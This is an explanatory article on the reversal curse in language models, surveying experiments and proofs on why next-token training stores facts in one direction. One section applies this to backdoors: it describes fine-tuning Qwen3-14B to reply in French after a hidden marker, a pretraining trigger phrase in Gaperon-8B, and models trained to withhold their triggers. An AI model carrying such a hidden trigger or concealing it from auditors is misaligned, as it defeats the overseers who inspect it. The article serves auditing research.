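# The reversal curse and what fine-tuning lets language models say about what they learned

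## The terms, and four questions to ask of a trained rule

The reversal curse is the failure of a language model trained on "A is B" to produce A when prompted with B. After training on the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", a model can often answer a question about what Daphne Barrington did, but it cannot answer one about who directed "A Journey Through Time". Berglund, Tong and colleagues named the effect in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) and showed it with invented celebrities like Barrington, whom a model could not have learned about elsewhere.

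A similar gap appears when training teaches a model a habit instead of a fact. Suppose a developer trains a model to reply in French whenever the prompt contains a certain odd string. The model may follow the rule reliably, and may even mention, when asked about its habits, that it sometimes answers in French, but still be unable to name the string. Whether this is the same failure as the Barrington one depends on exactly what the training made the model predict.

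### What next-token training predicts

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Training changes the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the tokens that actually came next in the training text become more probable. For a text of D tokens, training lowers this loss:

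L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 to D

Each term is the penalty for one token. It is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. If each word counts as one token, the Barrington sentence produces these penalties, among others:

| Token to predict | What the model can read while predicting it |
|---|---|
| Daphne | nothing |
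| Barrington | Daphne |
| director | Daphne Barrington is the |
| Journey | Daphne Barrington is the director of "A |
| Time | Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through |

Everything in the left column is a prediction target, a token the model is trained to produce rather than only read as context. The name and the title are both prediction targets here, but the model learns to produce the title from the name. Answering "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" requires producing the name from the title, and no line has the name on the left and the title on the right.

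The source is the item that comes first in the training sentence (Daphne Barrington), and the target is the item that follows it (the director of "A Journey Through Time"). They keep these labels even when a later question reverses their order, as they do in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026). The forward direction is the order in training, and the reverse direction is the opposite order. The paper's experiments give a reason to care about prediction targets. Models trained to restore blanked-out words could answer reverse questions, but when the experimenters never blanked out the source, accuracy on those questions fell to 0% on all three datasets where they could run the test.

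The rules of probability relate the two directions, but training on one does not ensure that a network learns the other. For a text of two tokens, the loss is −log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁), and for any consistent distribution p(x₁) p(x₂ | x₁) equals p(x₂) p(x₁ | x₂). Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Factorization Curse* that a network can still give the first product a high value and the second a low one. The loss contains only the first product, so it does not force the network's answers to the two kinds of prompt to agree.

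"A is B" is shorthand, and the reverse need not be a literal swap of words. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) require only that the reverse be a sensible question whose answer follows from the trained fact. If the trained fact is "The capital of France is Paris", the reverse question is "Which country has Paris as its capital?"

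### In weights and in context

Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a small dataset, of a model that has already been pretrained on a large body of general text. It can change every weight in the model. A method that uses fewer computing resources is to train a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, a small set of extra weights, while the original weights stay fixed. The adapter adds the product of two much smaller matrices to a weight matrix in the model. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, which holds 25 million numbers, a rank-1 adapter (one column times one row) holds 10,000 numbers and a rank-64 adapter holds 640,000. Removing the adapter restores the original model, which makes before-and-after comparisons easy.

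Information is "in weights" if training stored it in the model's original weights or in an adapter, and "in context" if it is in the current prompt. The reversal curse concerns information in weights. When Berglund and colleagues put a statement about a celebrity in the prompt, after three solved examples, and asked for it in reverse, GPT-3 models of four sizes scored 100%, except that the smallest scored 96.67% in one of the two orders. When they instead fine-tuned GPT-3 on such statements and asked for the reverse without including them in the prompt, it scored close to 0%.

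Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, repeated the comparison with the whole training set, mainly using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. With all the documents in its prompt, the model picked the right name out of four nearly every time. After fine-tuning on the same documents, it was almost always wrong, which is worse than guessing. Their explanation, which fits the table above, is that the fine-tuned model always preferred names it had learned to produce as targets during training, whatever description came before. So the models can draw the reverse inference when both halves of the fact are in the prompt, but they have no way to get from the second half to the first when only the weights hold the connection.

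### Messages that the model reads and never predicts

Fine-tuning for chat adds another asymmetry. The training data consist of prompts paired with replies, and the usual loss counts the replies only. For a prompt P and a reply of tokens r₁, r₂ and so on, it is

L = −Σ log p(rⱼ | P, r₁ … rⱼ₋₁), summed over the tokens of the reply,

averaged over all reply tokens in the dataset. The user's message appears only to the right of the bar, so the model reads it and never has to predict it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for developers, gives the standard reason: the model should learn to answer, and a loss on the questions wastes training signal and can lead it to memorise them.

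Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, fine-tuned 525 models with different weights on prompt and reply tokens. The conventional setting, which counts only the reply, did not give the best average over five benchmarks in any of their 15 pairings of model and dataset. The best setting beat it by 6.55% on average, with gains ranging from under 1% to about 20%. A developer might therefore have good reason to count the prompt as well.

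Turning on the loss for the whole conversation would still not teach the reverse direction, because the model would learn to predict the user's message from the text before it, and the reply comes after. The reversal curse also occurs without the reply-only loss. Berglund and colleagues kept the loss on prompts in their sweep of GPT-3 training settings, and accuracy in the reverse direction was still near zero.

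### One rule, four questions

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, built a model that fits the French case described at the start. They took 500 ordinary English prompts with their replies and picked 150 at random. They put a rare marker (the word SYNTH between vertical bars) in front of each of these prompts and had the replies translated into French. They left the other 350 unchanged and fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, on the mixture. The behaviour is what the fine-tuned model has learned to do, here replying in French. The trigger is the feature of a prompt that sets the behaviour off, here the marker. Under the usual loss, the French words are prediction targets and the marker is only context.

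Researchers call such a rule a backdoor, especially when someone has planted it in secret. The trigger can also come from pretraining. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a nine-token Latin phrase during pretraining that switches the model's output from English to French. Ordinary use reveals such a trigger only by accident. To find the phrase by testing, "you would have to guess it" (*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, 2026), so a model that could name its trigger would save an auditor a nearly hopeless search.

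Four things are worth asking about the French model, and they are easy to run together.

| Question | What training contained | What the test asks for | Step involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it act on the rule? | marker, then French reply | a French reply, given the marker | forward direction |
| Can it describe the behaviour? | marker, then French reply | "I sometimes reply in French", given a general question about its habits | from doing to describing |
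| Can it name the trigger from the behaviour? | marker, then French reply | the marker, given the French reply or a mention of it | reverse direction |
| Would it act if trained only on a statement of the rule? | "This model replies in French when it sees the marker" | a French reply, given the marker | from describing to doing |

A model that answers everything in French has not learned the rule, so a test of whether it acts on the rule has to look at replies both with and without the trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) defines a backdoor as behaviour that appears at a high rate with the trigger and at a low rate without it. Kutsyk and Zieliński score replies by a language detector's confidence that they are French, then subtract the score without the trigger from the score with it. Over one training run of 160 steps, the difference rose from 0.00 at step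 10 to 0.26 at step 100 and 0.96 at the end. This success is expected, because the loss trains the model in this direction, from trigger to behaviour.

Describing the behaviour is a different kind of task. The sentence "I sometimes reply in French" appears nowhere in the 500 training examples. If the model produces it, the model is giving a self-report, which is a statement in words of a learned behaviour or trigger. Behavioural self-awareness is the ability to describe a learned behaviour without examples in the prompt and without training to describe it. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, found a coarse form of it in GPT-4.1. Versions that fine-tuning had made harmful rated themselves as more harmful than the original model rated itself, and more harmful than versions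 repaired by later training rated themselves. Rating one's own harmfulness correctly is easier than naming a particular habit. But Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, induced the ability with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, so a small change to a model can be enough to produce it.

Only naming the trigger is a strict reversal. Training raised the probability of French given the marker, and the test requires the model to produce the marker given French, just as the question about the film title requires it to produce Barrington. The match is closest when the tester gives the model a French reply and asks for the prompt that led to it. An auditor is more likely to ask directly what triggers the behaviour, which requires the model to describe its behaviour as well as reverse the rule. Shen and colleagues asked directly,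 and their models trained with plain fine-tuning scored zero. The French rule also has a difficulty that the Barrington sentence lacks, because French replies have many possible causes, while only one person directed the film. In pretraining text, the most common cause by far must be a question in French, so a model can reasonably give that answer without having learned anything about the marker.

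The last question turns the second one around. The model never sees a French reply in fine-tuning, only a sentence about one, and has to do what the sentence describes. This requires out-of-context reasoning, which means drawing a conclusion from training data that is not in the current prompt. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained models on statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and then gave them a question to answer as Pangolin. The models replied in German without any German examples in the fine-tuning data, but only when that data held many paraphrases of each statement. The task doesn't require a reversal, but the wording can introduce one if the statement mentions the reply before the trigger. An experimenter who wants to test only whether a model can act on a description therefore has to keep the order fixed.

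A model's success or failure on one question is therefore weak evidence about the others. If a change to training lets a model recover Barrington from her film, that result is directly relevant to whether the model can name triggers, but it doesn't show whether the model can describe its habits. If a model outputs "I sometimes reply in French", this doesn't show that it has overcome the reversal curse, because nobody has yet prompted it for a source.

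A wrong answer also has more than one possible cause. If the French model cannot name its marker, training may never have stored a path from French to the marker. The weights may instead hold usable information that this question fails to elicit, in which case another prompt or an added adapter might succeed. Or a developer may have trained the model to withhold the marker. Kutsyk and Zieliński distinguish that last case, noting that methods for eliciting suppressed facts assume the model knows them, meaning that it reveals them under some conditions but censors them most of the time. Their 500 examples do not train the French model to keep secrets, so its failure to name its marker is not by itself evidence that it is hiding anything.

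## How the reversal curse was shown for facts

Using invented celebrities let Berglund and colleagues control the order in which a model read each fact. For real people, only the model's developer could know that order. They had GPT-4 write the names and descriptions, paired them at random, and divided the pairs into three subsets of 30. In the first subset, the name always came before the description, as in the Barrington sentence. In the second, the description came first ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne"). In the third, each fact appeared in both orders, in separate documents.

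The researchers tested only the first two subsets. They added the third because the model could learn from it that such facts can be stated in either order, and apply that pattern to the others. They wrote 30 paraphrases of every fact per order, since paraphrases had helped in their earlier chatbot experiments. In the first two subsets, every paraphrase of a fact kept the name and description in the same order. The training set contained 3,600 short documents.

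After fine-tuning GPT-3 on these, they gave it prompts it had not met in training, ten for each direction. Some were questions ("Who is the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'?") and others were sentences to complete. An answer counted only if it matched the right one word for word. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, scored as follows:

| Order in training | Same order in the test | Reverse order in the test |
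|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is low partly because a long description is harder to match word for word than a name, but this does not explain the zeros. For the name-first facts, guessing blindly among the 30 correct names would have scored 3.3%. A score below that fits the explanation that Lampinen and colleagues gave for their fine-tuned Gemini model. Here the model would answer with names it had learned as targets, which come from the second subset and are always wrong for these questions.

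### The correct name was no likelier than a random one

A model can get every answer wrong even if training left a weak reverse link. Suppose fine-tuning raised the probability of "Daphne Barrington", after a mention of her film, from one in a million to one in a thousand. The model would still output something else, and its answer would be marked wrong.

To rule this out, Berglund and colleagues compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a name picked at random from the training set. For each of the 30 name-first facts, they averaged each name's log-probability over ten different prompts containing the description. They did this for three fine-tuning runs of each of four sizes of GPT-3, which made 12 comparisons.

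Neither of two statistical tests found a significant difference between the correct name and a random one in any of the 12 runs. The lowest p-value was 0.07, in a run where the random name was ahead. The random name had the higher average in 11 of the 12 runs. In one run of the largest model, the averages were −10.47 for the correct name and −10.28 for the random one, or about 1 chance in 35,000 against 1 in 29,000. With only 30 names, the tests could have missed a faint effect. But in the one run where the correct name was ahead, it was ahead by a factor of only about 1.3, whereas after training on the same number of documents in the forward direction, the model gave the right name 96.7% of the time.

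A language model learns to predict what people write, so in principle it could have inferred "B is A" and still not output it. Berglund and colleagues grant this and make their claim about prediction instead. People often state a fact in both orders, often within one document. A model that had learned this pattern in pretraining would therefore assign a higher probability to "B is A" after training on "A is B", but GPT-3 did not.

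They tried hard to make the effect go away:

- Going from 350 million weights to 175 billion made no difference, and neither did varying the learning rate and batch size, both for the smallest GPT-3 and for Llama-7b, an open model from Meta.
- Neither the paraphrases nor the subset with both orders helped.
- A larger dataset of 40,000 documents, with 100 facts per subset and 100 paraphrases each, brought the smallest GPT-3 to 99.9% in the trained order on description-first facts. In reverse it scored 0.0% on both subsets.
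- Prompt tuning leaves the model's weights alone and trains a short run of input vectors. Llama-7b, tuned this way on 30 versions of the Barrington fact, found her name no easier to predict after her own film than after someone else's description.

A separate experiment that used instructions instead of celebrity facts showed the same pattern. Berglund and colleagues concede that a negative result cannot cover every set-up. Some later changes to training do restore recall in the reverse direction, including the masked training that Coda-Forno and colleagues tested.

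### Celebrities and their parents

In a second experiment, Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-4 on real facts without fine-tuning it. They asked it for the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb. It named a parent 79% of the time, which yielded 1,573 child-parent pairs. They then asked it to name a child of each parent. Since the model might name a sibling, they asked ten times and counted a success if the celebrity came up at least once. GPT-4 succeeded for 33% of the pairs. For instance, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

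The two percentages were measured on different sets of pairs. The 33% covers only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, so its forward score on those pairs is 100% by construction, and the drop is steeper than the headline numbers suggest. This selection also biases the test toward the forward direction, because it kept only facts that GPT-4 could recall from the celebrity's name.

The larger problem is that nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on. Berglund and colleagues suspect that sentences with the parent first are rare in its training data, which is plausible because people write about Tom Cruise much more often than about his mother, but they couldn't check. GPT-4 may get a pair right in both directions because its training data stated the fact in both directions, and it may fail on a pair because the data contained very little about the parent under any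 wording.

Privacy training is another possible cause. OpenAI may have fine-tuned GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about individuals, so the model might decline to say whose mother Mary Lee Pfeiffer is even if it could. To check, Berglund and colleagues ran the test on the Llama-1 base models, which had no instruction tuning or training on human feedback. All of them were much better at naming the parent than the child, so privacy training cannot explain the whole effect, though it may have lowered GPT-4's score. This test makes it likely that the reversal curse affects ordinary knowledge in deployed models, but the proof that the curse exists comes from the experiment with invented celebrities.

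### Models trained from scratch

Models learn most of their facts in pretraining, which fine-tuning on a few thousand sentences reproduces poorly. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by training models from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography began with the person's name and gave their birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and employer's city.

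For half of the people, the training data also included reverse questions with answers, such as who was born on a certain day in Princeton, so the model could learn what such questions require. Allen-Zhu and Li then asked the same kind of question about the other half, whose biographies were in the training data but whose reverse questions were not.

They set ten tasks of this kind. Some do not meet Jeon and colleagues' condition for a fair reversal, because several people may share a birth date. The easiest task avoids this problem almost entirely, because it gave all six attributes and required only the first name, out of 400 possible ones. Accuracy was near zero on this task too.

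Accuracy on reverse questions stayed near zero when each person had five differently worded biographies with the sentences in random order, and also when every sentence opened with the person's full name. Models trained on five shuffled biographies per person answered forward questions with an average accuracy above 96%. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried up to 5 million people and models about 5.5 times as large, built on the GPT-2, Llama and Mistral designs, but this did not help with reverse questions. Accuracy rose only when they moved the name after some of the attributes in the biographies, which meant that questions about the name were no longer reverse questions.

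They conclude that generative language models "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period". Their data support a narrower claim, that left-to-right models can't do this when they have seen each fact in only one order. The evidence for that claim is very strong. It rules out the explanation that the curse is specific to fine-tuning and, because the models had been trained on the same kind of question about 50,000 other people, the explanation that they misunderstood the question.

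Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 on text that nearly always occurs in one order. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next one 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time, over 2,873 sentence pairs. They present this only as an illustration, because they could not control GPT-4's training data.

GPT-4 got around the reversal curse when asked for the Bible verse before a given one. It wrote down the given verse's number, subtracted one, and recalled the verse with that number. It could go from text to number and from number to text because verse numbers appear sometimes before and sometimes after the text in the training data. So a correct answer to a reverse question does not always mean that the model has a direct path from B to A.

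### Tracing the effect to training data

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, worked backward from a model's outputs to the training texts that influenced them. An influence function estimates how much an output's probability would change if a given text were added to the training data, without retraining the model. They applied this method to models with up to 52 billion weights. For the sentence "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the most influential training texts consistently mentioned the office before the name.

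To test whether the order was responsible, the experimenters wrote texts about things that do not exist. They measured how much each text influenced the output "Zorald Pfaff" after the prompt "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was". Texts that put the office before the name had high influence under many wordings, while texts that put the name first had much less. Deleting the office from the name-first texts did not change their remaining influence, so it came from the words "Zorald Pfaff" alone and not from the connection between man and office. Texts about an invented substance called gleem, which consists of hydrogenium and oxium, gave the same result.

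The effect also appeared in translation. When the model translated from English into Mandarin, the 100 most influential texts were mostly English passages followed by their Mandarin versions. Swapping the two halves of these texts cut their influence at least tenfold, according to the study's summary. In the one example printed in full, the score fell about fourfold, from 0.116 to 0.030, but a Mandarin text without any English scored 0.020, so the swap removed most of what the English had contributed.

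Grosse and colleagues warn that influence functions approximate small changes around the model's final weights. The approximation could miss generalisation across word order that a model learns over a long training run. The models were also private, so outsiders cannot repeat the work. Berglund and colleagues, and Allen-Zhu and Li, actually trained models instead of estimating the effects of training, though they used invented facts. Such different methods are unlikely to produce the same asymmetry by accident.

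### When both items are on the page

GPT-3 could reverse facts given in its prompt, but models seem to need a certain scale to do this. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) reports an in-context reversal curse in small GPT-2-type models, measured on statements such as "The son of Michael is John". It cites Mistral, which had far more pretraining, as a model in which the curse fades.

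Multiple-choice questions are a more puzzling exception, because the fact is in the weights and only the two items are in context. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six open chat models with 7 to 13 billion weights on the one-way celebrity facts of Berglund and colleagues, then asked each question both as an open question and with four options. The ranges below run from the worst model to the best. The open-question scores measure how many words of the right answer appear in the reply, and guessing among four options gives 25%.

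| Order in training | Question gives | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | name (forward) | 91.5–97.4% | 65.3–74.7% |
| Name first | description (reverse) | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description first | description (forward) | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |
| Description first | name (reverse) | 4.9–11.1% | 24.2–28.2% |

The second row is the exception, because models that could almost never produce Barrington's name from her film could usually pick it out of four options. More strangely, the models in the third row easily produced Uriah Hawthorne's name when asked openly but did no better than guessing when his name was one of the options.

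Lin and colleagues explain both rows by the models' tendency to recall facts starting from names. When told to write down the relevant fact before choosing, the models made a name the subject of that fact in 70% to 100% of cases. A model can answer a question about a name-first fact this way, by recalling what it learned about each of the four names and comparing that with the question. The method fails for description-first facts because the model can't recall Hawthorne's symphony from his name. One model, asked who composed "Abyssal Melodies", wrote that it was Xavier Pendleton, another of the options, and chose him.

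Accuracy stayed at the level of guessing even when the number of passes through the description-first data was raised from 3 to 20. Practice questions about other celebrities improved only the answers about those celebrities.

Lin and colleagues see the second row as a counterexample to the claim that models cannot grasp that A and B are equivalent. But if their own explanation is right, the models never went from B to A. They saw A among the options and recalled B from it, in the forward direction. The third row is hard to explain with the simpler account that models just pick whichever option appeared with the question's words in training, because the right pair had appeared together just as often.

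The second row shows success, but the fine-tuned Gemini model of Lampinen and colleagues did worse than guessing on reverse questions with four names. The choice of wrong options could explain the difference. Lin and colleagues drew all four options from the same subset as the fact, so for a name-first fact, the model had not learned to produce any of the wrong names as a target.

Lampinen and colleagues found that fine-tuning sometimes did produce correct reversals when the facts belonged to a larger structure of knowledge, unlike the celebrity facts, which are unrelated to one another.

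### Why famous facts hide it

Chatbots usually answer reverse questions correctly when people test them, because popular facts appear in both orders in the training data. A model trained on both "Paris is the capital of France" and "The capital of France is Paris" doesn't have to reverse either sentence to answer.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) note in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the curse persists even in models trained on trillions of tokens because of Zipf's law, under which a few items in a body of text are very common and most are very rare. A fact that the internet states only a handful of times may well appear in the same order each time. A tester who wants to see the curse in a deployed model has to look among these rare facts.

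### Models of 2025 and 2026

GPT-3, Llama-1 and the 2023 version of GPT-4 are now outdated, but the basic experiment still gives the same result. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), a pretrained model learned 100 invented marriages in one direction only ("The husband of Alice is ..."), and its accuracy in the reverse direction stayed at zero throughout training. The same happened with parent-child pairs. Reverse accuracy rose only after the experimenters added data designed to create the missing reverse link.

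The best evidence for large commercial models comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Direct questions asked for the item that comes second in the Wikipedia text, and reverse questions asked for the item that comes first. To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the passage up to the second item and checked whether it could supply the rest. A model counted as knowing the fact only if it usually answered all four open questions correctly, two direct and two reverse.

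GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts by this measure, yet they could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning before answering. Rare facts were harder to recall, and reverse questions were harder than direct ones unless they came with answer options. When the models reasoned first, they recalled 40–65% of the stored facts they had otherwise missed, with especially large gains for rare facts and reverse questions.

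These figures show that the asymmetry persists in much stronger models, and that users will encounter it less often if they let the model think. They cannot be compared with GPT-4's 33% on celebrity parents, because the 25–33% counts failures in either direction and on any wording.

Calderon and colleagues interpret reversal failures as failures to recall knowledge that the model has stored. Their evidence fits equally well with the model storing the fact only in the forward direction, from the first item to the second. Their test for storage gives the model the first item and asks for the second, so a model can pass without storing any link from the second back to the first. A multiple-choice question lists the first item among its options, so the model can work forward from each option, as the models in Lin and colleagues' study seem to have done. Reasoning could also help if the model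 generates candidates and tests each one by recalling facts about it, much as GPT-4 used verse numbers to step back through the Bible. "Stored but not recalled" fairly describes the fact as a whole, but leaves open whether the weights hold anything that leads from the second item to the first.

### Backward recall in people

People also find it harder to recall a list backwards than forwards, as psychologists have repeatedly shown. Reciting the alphabet from Z to A, for example, is slow. The two directions may depend on different mechanisms. In a 1995 study by Li and Lewandowsky, which Berglund and colleagues cite, changing the visual and spatial layout of the material affected only backward recall. Other primates often fail to apply what they learned in one temporal order to the reverse order. But Berglund and colleagues know of no human case as stark as their result in language models,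 where the reverse direction is missing altogether. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate, without having tested anyone, that an average Chinese person with a middle-school education could supply the first character of a common four-character idiom from the other three more than 80% of the time, on a task that was hard for GPT-4. The comparison between people and models is loose, because most of the psychological work concerns lists that people had just studied, and reciting digits backwards is a different task from naming a director when someone mentions her film.

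## Why next-token training stores one direction

Training lowers the loss in many small steps, and the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, gives the direction of each step. To produce probabilities, a network first computes a score, the logit, for every token it could output. The probability of token v is e^ℓᵥ divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens, where ℓᵥ is the logit of v. When the network predicts one token from a context c, the slope of the loss with respect to each logit is

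∂L/∂ℓᵥ = p(v | c) − 1 if v is the token that came next, and p(v | c) if it is not

A gradient descent step raises the logit of the token that came next in that context and lowers all the others. No step on the Barrington sentence therefore raises the logit of her name in a context that contains the title, which is what answering the reverse question requires. Jeon and colleagues describe the curse this way, saying that the forward sentence never directly reinforces the reverse prediction. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) had already attributed the curse partly to the training objective.

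This argument would also imply that a model fails on new questions in the order it was trained on. The questions that Berglund and colleagues put to GPT-3 were not in its training data in either direction, yet it answered up to 96.7% of them correctly when the order matched the training data. A training step that improves one prediction changes weights that the network also uses in other contexts, which is how the forward direction carried over to new wordings. The argument does not explain why the change has so little effect on prompts that contain the target and ask for the source.

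*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) mentions the conjecture that when a model learns "A is B", the training step does not update the tokens of B because they are not yet in the context. This is true of the weights that read B, but some models use the same vector to read a token and to score it as an output, so making B more likely also changes how the model later reads B. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trained models with shared and with separate vectors on entities with two-token names, and both kinds scored 0.0% on reversed facts. So changing the vector for B isn't enough unless the change also makes the model more likely to produce A from B.

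### One layer and two marriages

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks in which a mechanism known as attention determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. Ma, Huang and colleagues, in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, reduce the transformer to a single layer, which is small enough to follow every weight. A prompt consists of an entity s and a relation r, and the answer is another entity. Each token has an embedding, a vector z that represents it. The logits of all the possible answers are

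logits = ½ W zₛ + ½ W zᵣ

where W is a matrix that training adjusts. The two halves reflect an assumption that attention stays fixed and always weighs the entity and the relation equally. The embeddings of the entities and of the forward relation are one-hot, meaning that each has a 1 in a position of its own and 0 everywhere else, so no two of these tokens have anything in common. The reverse relation is the forward one with its sign flipped: if "husband" is z, then "wife" is −z.

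With one-hot embeddings, W zₛ is the column of W that belongs to s. Suppose the training data contain two facts, that Alice's husband is Bob and that Carol's husband is Dan. Solving the equations in the proof for these two couples gives the matrix below, multiplied by 12 to get whole numbers. Each column belongs to a token in the prompt and each row to a possible answer.

| Answer | Alice | Carol | Bob | Dan | husband |
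|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Carol | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Bob | 7 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Dan | −5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Training has filled the lower-left block, which leads from the wives to the husbands, with 7 for each real couple and −5 for each wrong pairing. When the prompt is "Alice, husband", Bob's logit is half of 7 plus half of 2, or 4.5. The other three logits are −1.5, so Bob's probability is about 99%.

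The upper-right block of the entity columns, which would map husbands back to wives, is all zeros. When the prompt is "Bob, wife", Bob's column therefore contributes nothing, and "wife" contributes half of the last column with its signs flipped. Alice and Carol each get a logit of 1, and Bob and Dan each get −1, so the model gives each woman a probability of about 44%. With longer training, all the entries grow in proportion. The probability of the correct forward answer approaches 1, while the reverse answer approaches an even split between Alice and Carol.

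The columns for Bob and Dan are empty because an entity's column affects the output only when that entity is in the prompt, and neither of them is ever in a training prompt. (W is the product of two trained matrices, so traces of the random starting weights survive in these columns, but they become small relative to the entries that training keeps enlarging.) No rewording of the prompt could get this model to produce Alice's name from Bob's. Of the three kinds of failure that are easily confused here, this is the one in which the mapping was never stored.

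Theorem 3.3 in the paper states the result for two or more pairs. If the training data contain only forward facts, then after a prompt with target b and the reverse relation, the right source has exactly the same logit as every other source. The proof relies on the known tendency of gradient descent, when training a product of two matrices, to approach the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among all those that get every training fact right by a fixed margin. The nuclear norm is a measure of size that tends to be smaller for matrices made up of few independent patterns. A link from Bob to Alice would increase the norm without helping on any training fact, so the solution with the smallest norm omits it.

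The theorem also assumes that this smallest solution is unique and that the two matrices are wide enough to represent it. The lemma behind the proof guarantees only that training heads toward a point that meets the conditions every optimum must meet, and such a point may not be an optimum. But when Ma and colleagues trained the one-layer model on ten pairs, the weights matched the predicted matrix, and the right answers to reverse prompts ranked about as low as they had before training.

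This result depends mostly on the assumption of one-hot embeddings, which ensure that training on other tokens cannot change how the model reads Bob. The other assumptions matter less. Letting attention shift weight between Bob and the relation would only mix two columns that both give Alice and Carol equal scores. Making "wife" the opposite of "husband" puts the women ahead of the men, but the women would tie without it. (This assumption matters more for the paper's remedy, which adds sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice".) In ordinary text, Bob's name would also serve as context for whatever words follow it, so his column would fill with links to those words instead of staying empty. Alice would be among them only if some sentence mentioned her after him.

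### Other pairs in both orders

The word "wife" never appeared in this model's training data, so it might seem unfair to expect the model to answer "Bob, wife". Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, had already studied models trained on many pairs in both orders and on the tested pairs in only one.

Their simplest model reads one token x and predicts one token y, with the logit

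ℓ(y | x) = xᵀ Θ y

where Θ is the matrix of trained weights. If x and y are one-hot vectors with their 1s in positions i and j, the forward logit is the entry Θᵢⱼ and the reverse logit is Θⱼᵢ. These are separate numbers, and training on x followed by y can raise Θᵢⱼ without raising Θⱼᵢ. Zhu and colleagues call this asymmetry of the weights the core reason for the curse.

They extend the result to random vectors, which in high dimensions are almost perpendicular to each other. Writing L for the training loss, L_rev for the loss on the missing reverse pair and t for training time, they prove that with high probability

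L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε

where ε can be as close to zero as one likes if the vectors have enough dimensions. With ε = 0.01, for example, the training loss could fall to a thousandth of its starting value and the reverse loss would still be at least 93% of its own. The bound also holds when training starts from pretrained weights, provided that the new pairs start out near chance.

For a one-layer transformer that learns three-token sentences (entity, relation, entity), they prove that the forward probability approaches 1. The reverse probability never exceeds 1/M, where M is the vocabulary size, so the model does no better than picking a token at random. Ma and colleagues' model, by contrast, narrows the answer to the wives, because the relation contributes to its logits.

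This difference exposes a weakness in the earlier proof. Under the proof's assumptions, the position that makes the prediction does not attend to itself. In a three-token sentence that position holds the relation, so the prediction depends only on the entity, and the model must give the same answers for "Bob's wife" and "Bob's husband". The simpler model has no relation token. Neither model can represent the rule that one relation is the inverse of the other, so seeing other couples in both orders could not have helped, however many there were. The proof shows that training does not create a reverse link by itself, but it provides little evidence about whether a model that could represent the rule would learn it from examples.

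Zhu and colleagues' experiment is more informative on this point. They trained a 24-layer GPT-2-style model with a vocabulary of 800 tokens on 140 pairs in both orders and another 60 in only one. This kind of network can take the relation into account, but over ten runs it did no better on the missing directions than a uniform guess. They also measured each entity's logit when the model had read only its partner. The logit was large for every direction in the training data and close to zero for the missing ones.

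A loss that treated both orders alike would remove the asymmetry, but much of what a language model has to learn works in only one direction. Zhu and colleagues point out that such a loss would also teach the model to turn "John is tall" into "tall is John".

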